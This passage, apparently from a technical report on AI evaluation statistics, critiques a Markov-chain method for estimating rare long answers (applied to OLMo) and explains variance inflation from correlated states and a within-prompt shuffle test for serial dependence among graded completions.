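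Eshra and colleagues compared the method with direct sampling in four configurations, running it five times in each. In all four, the average of the five estimates fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling, as did most of the individual estimates. This is good evidence against a large bias in the range tested, and they claim accuracy only in that range. However, an average of five runs is more precise than a single run, and they report no standard errors for their main results.

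To calculate a standard error, one has to allow for the similarity of neighbouring states. Unlike the order of completions, the order of states in a chain matters, and the dependence fades with distance if the chain moves freely. The time-series formula for the variance of an average therefore applies. With chains of ten states, dependence multiplies the variance of the estimated share passing the next threshold by

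1 + 2 Σₕ (1 − h/10) ρₕ, for h from 1 to 9

where ρₕ is the correlation between whether two states h steps apart pass that threshold. If ρₕ = 0.7^h, for instance, the factor is about 4.2, and 1,000 states are worth about 240 independent ones. The standard error of the OLMo estimate would then be about 23% of its value, compared with 14% if all the states were independent.

Duplicates are also common. The method adjusts its step size so that chains move on about 30% of steps and repeat the previous prompt on the other 70%. These repeats create more ties in answer length, which Eshra and colleagues say can bias the estimate. In one variant with 100 random numbers instead of 200, the first two thresholds were both 275 tokens. The formula would still multiply the estimate by 0.1 for the second round, even though the threshold had not risen. Eshra and colleagues gave no estimate for that case.

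The chains can also produce shared dependence. Several of the prompts that start a new round may come from one chain, and so descend from the same original prompt. If the new chains cannot leave the region where they began, running them longer does not reduce this dependence. Repeating the whole procedure with new starting prompts is a safer way to measure the error because it captures both kinds of dependence.

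### Shuffling completions within prompts

An evaluator can test for serial dependence if the file records the order in which the model generated the completions. The evaluator first calculates the correlation between grades across all pairs of neighbouring completions of the same prompt, measuring each grade as a deviation from the overall average. They then shuffle the order of the completions within each prompt and recalculate the correlation. Repeating the shuffle about 1,000 times shows how much the correlation varies by chance. If completions are independent given the prompt, every order is equally probable, so the original correlation should look like one of the shuffled ones. Tschisgale and Wulff likewise shuffled their series 1,000 times to find out how strong a cycle could appear by chance.

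In a simple model with both kinds of dependence, completions h places apart have correlation

ρ + (1 − ρ)φ^h

where ρ comes from shared risk and φ from serial dependence. Shuffling leaves the first term unchanged and spreads the second over all pairs of completions of the same prompt. The table gives expected values for a large number of prompts with 100 completions each. The first row is Example B, and the other two have φ = 0.5.

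| Dependence | Correlation of neighbours, original order | After shuffling within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Shared risk only | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Serial only | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.12 |

A drop after shuffling can reveal memory carried between sessions, or a model update partway through each prompt's run. Checking longer distances is also useful, because if the evaluator cycles through 20 seeds, neighbouring completions may show nothing unusual while those 20 places apart are identical. The test misses dependence that is unaffected by order, such as that produced by draws from a Pólya urn, a judge's misreading of a prompt, or server conditions that stay the same throughout a prompt's run.

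Shuffling grades within each prompt cannot reveal shared risk because each prompt keeps the same number of failures. In Example B, the correlation is 0.10 both before and after shuffling. This correlation reflects shared risk, and the evaluator can estimate it from the prompt labels without shuffling, but only if the sample includes risky prompts.
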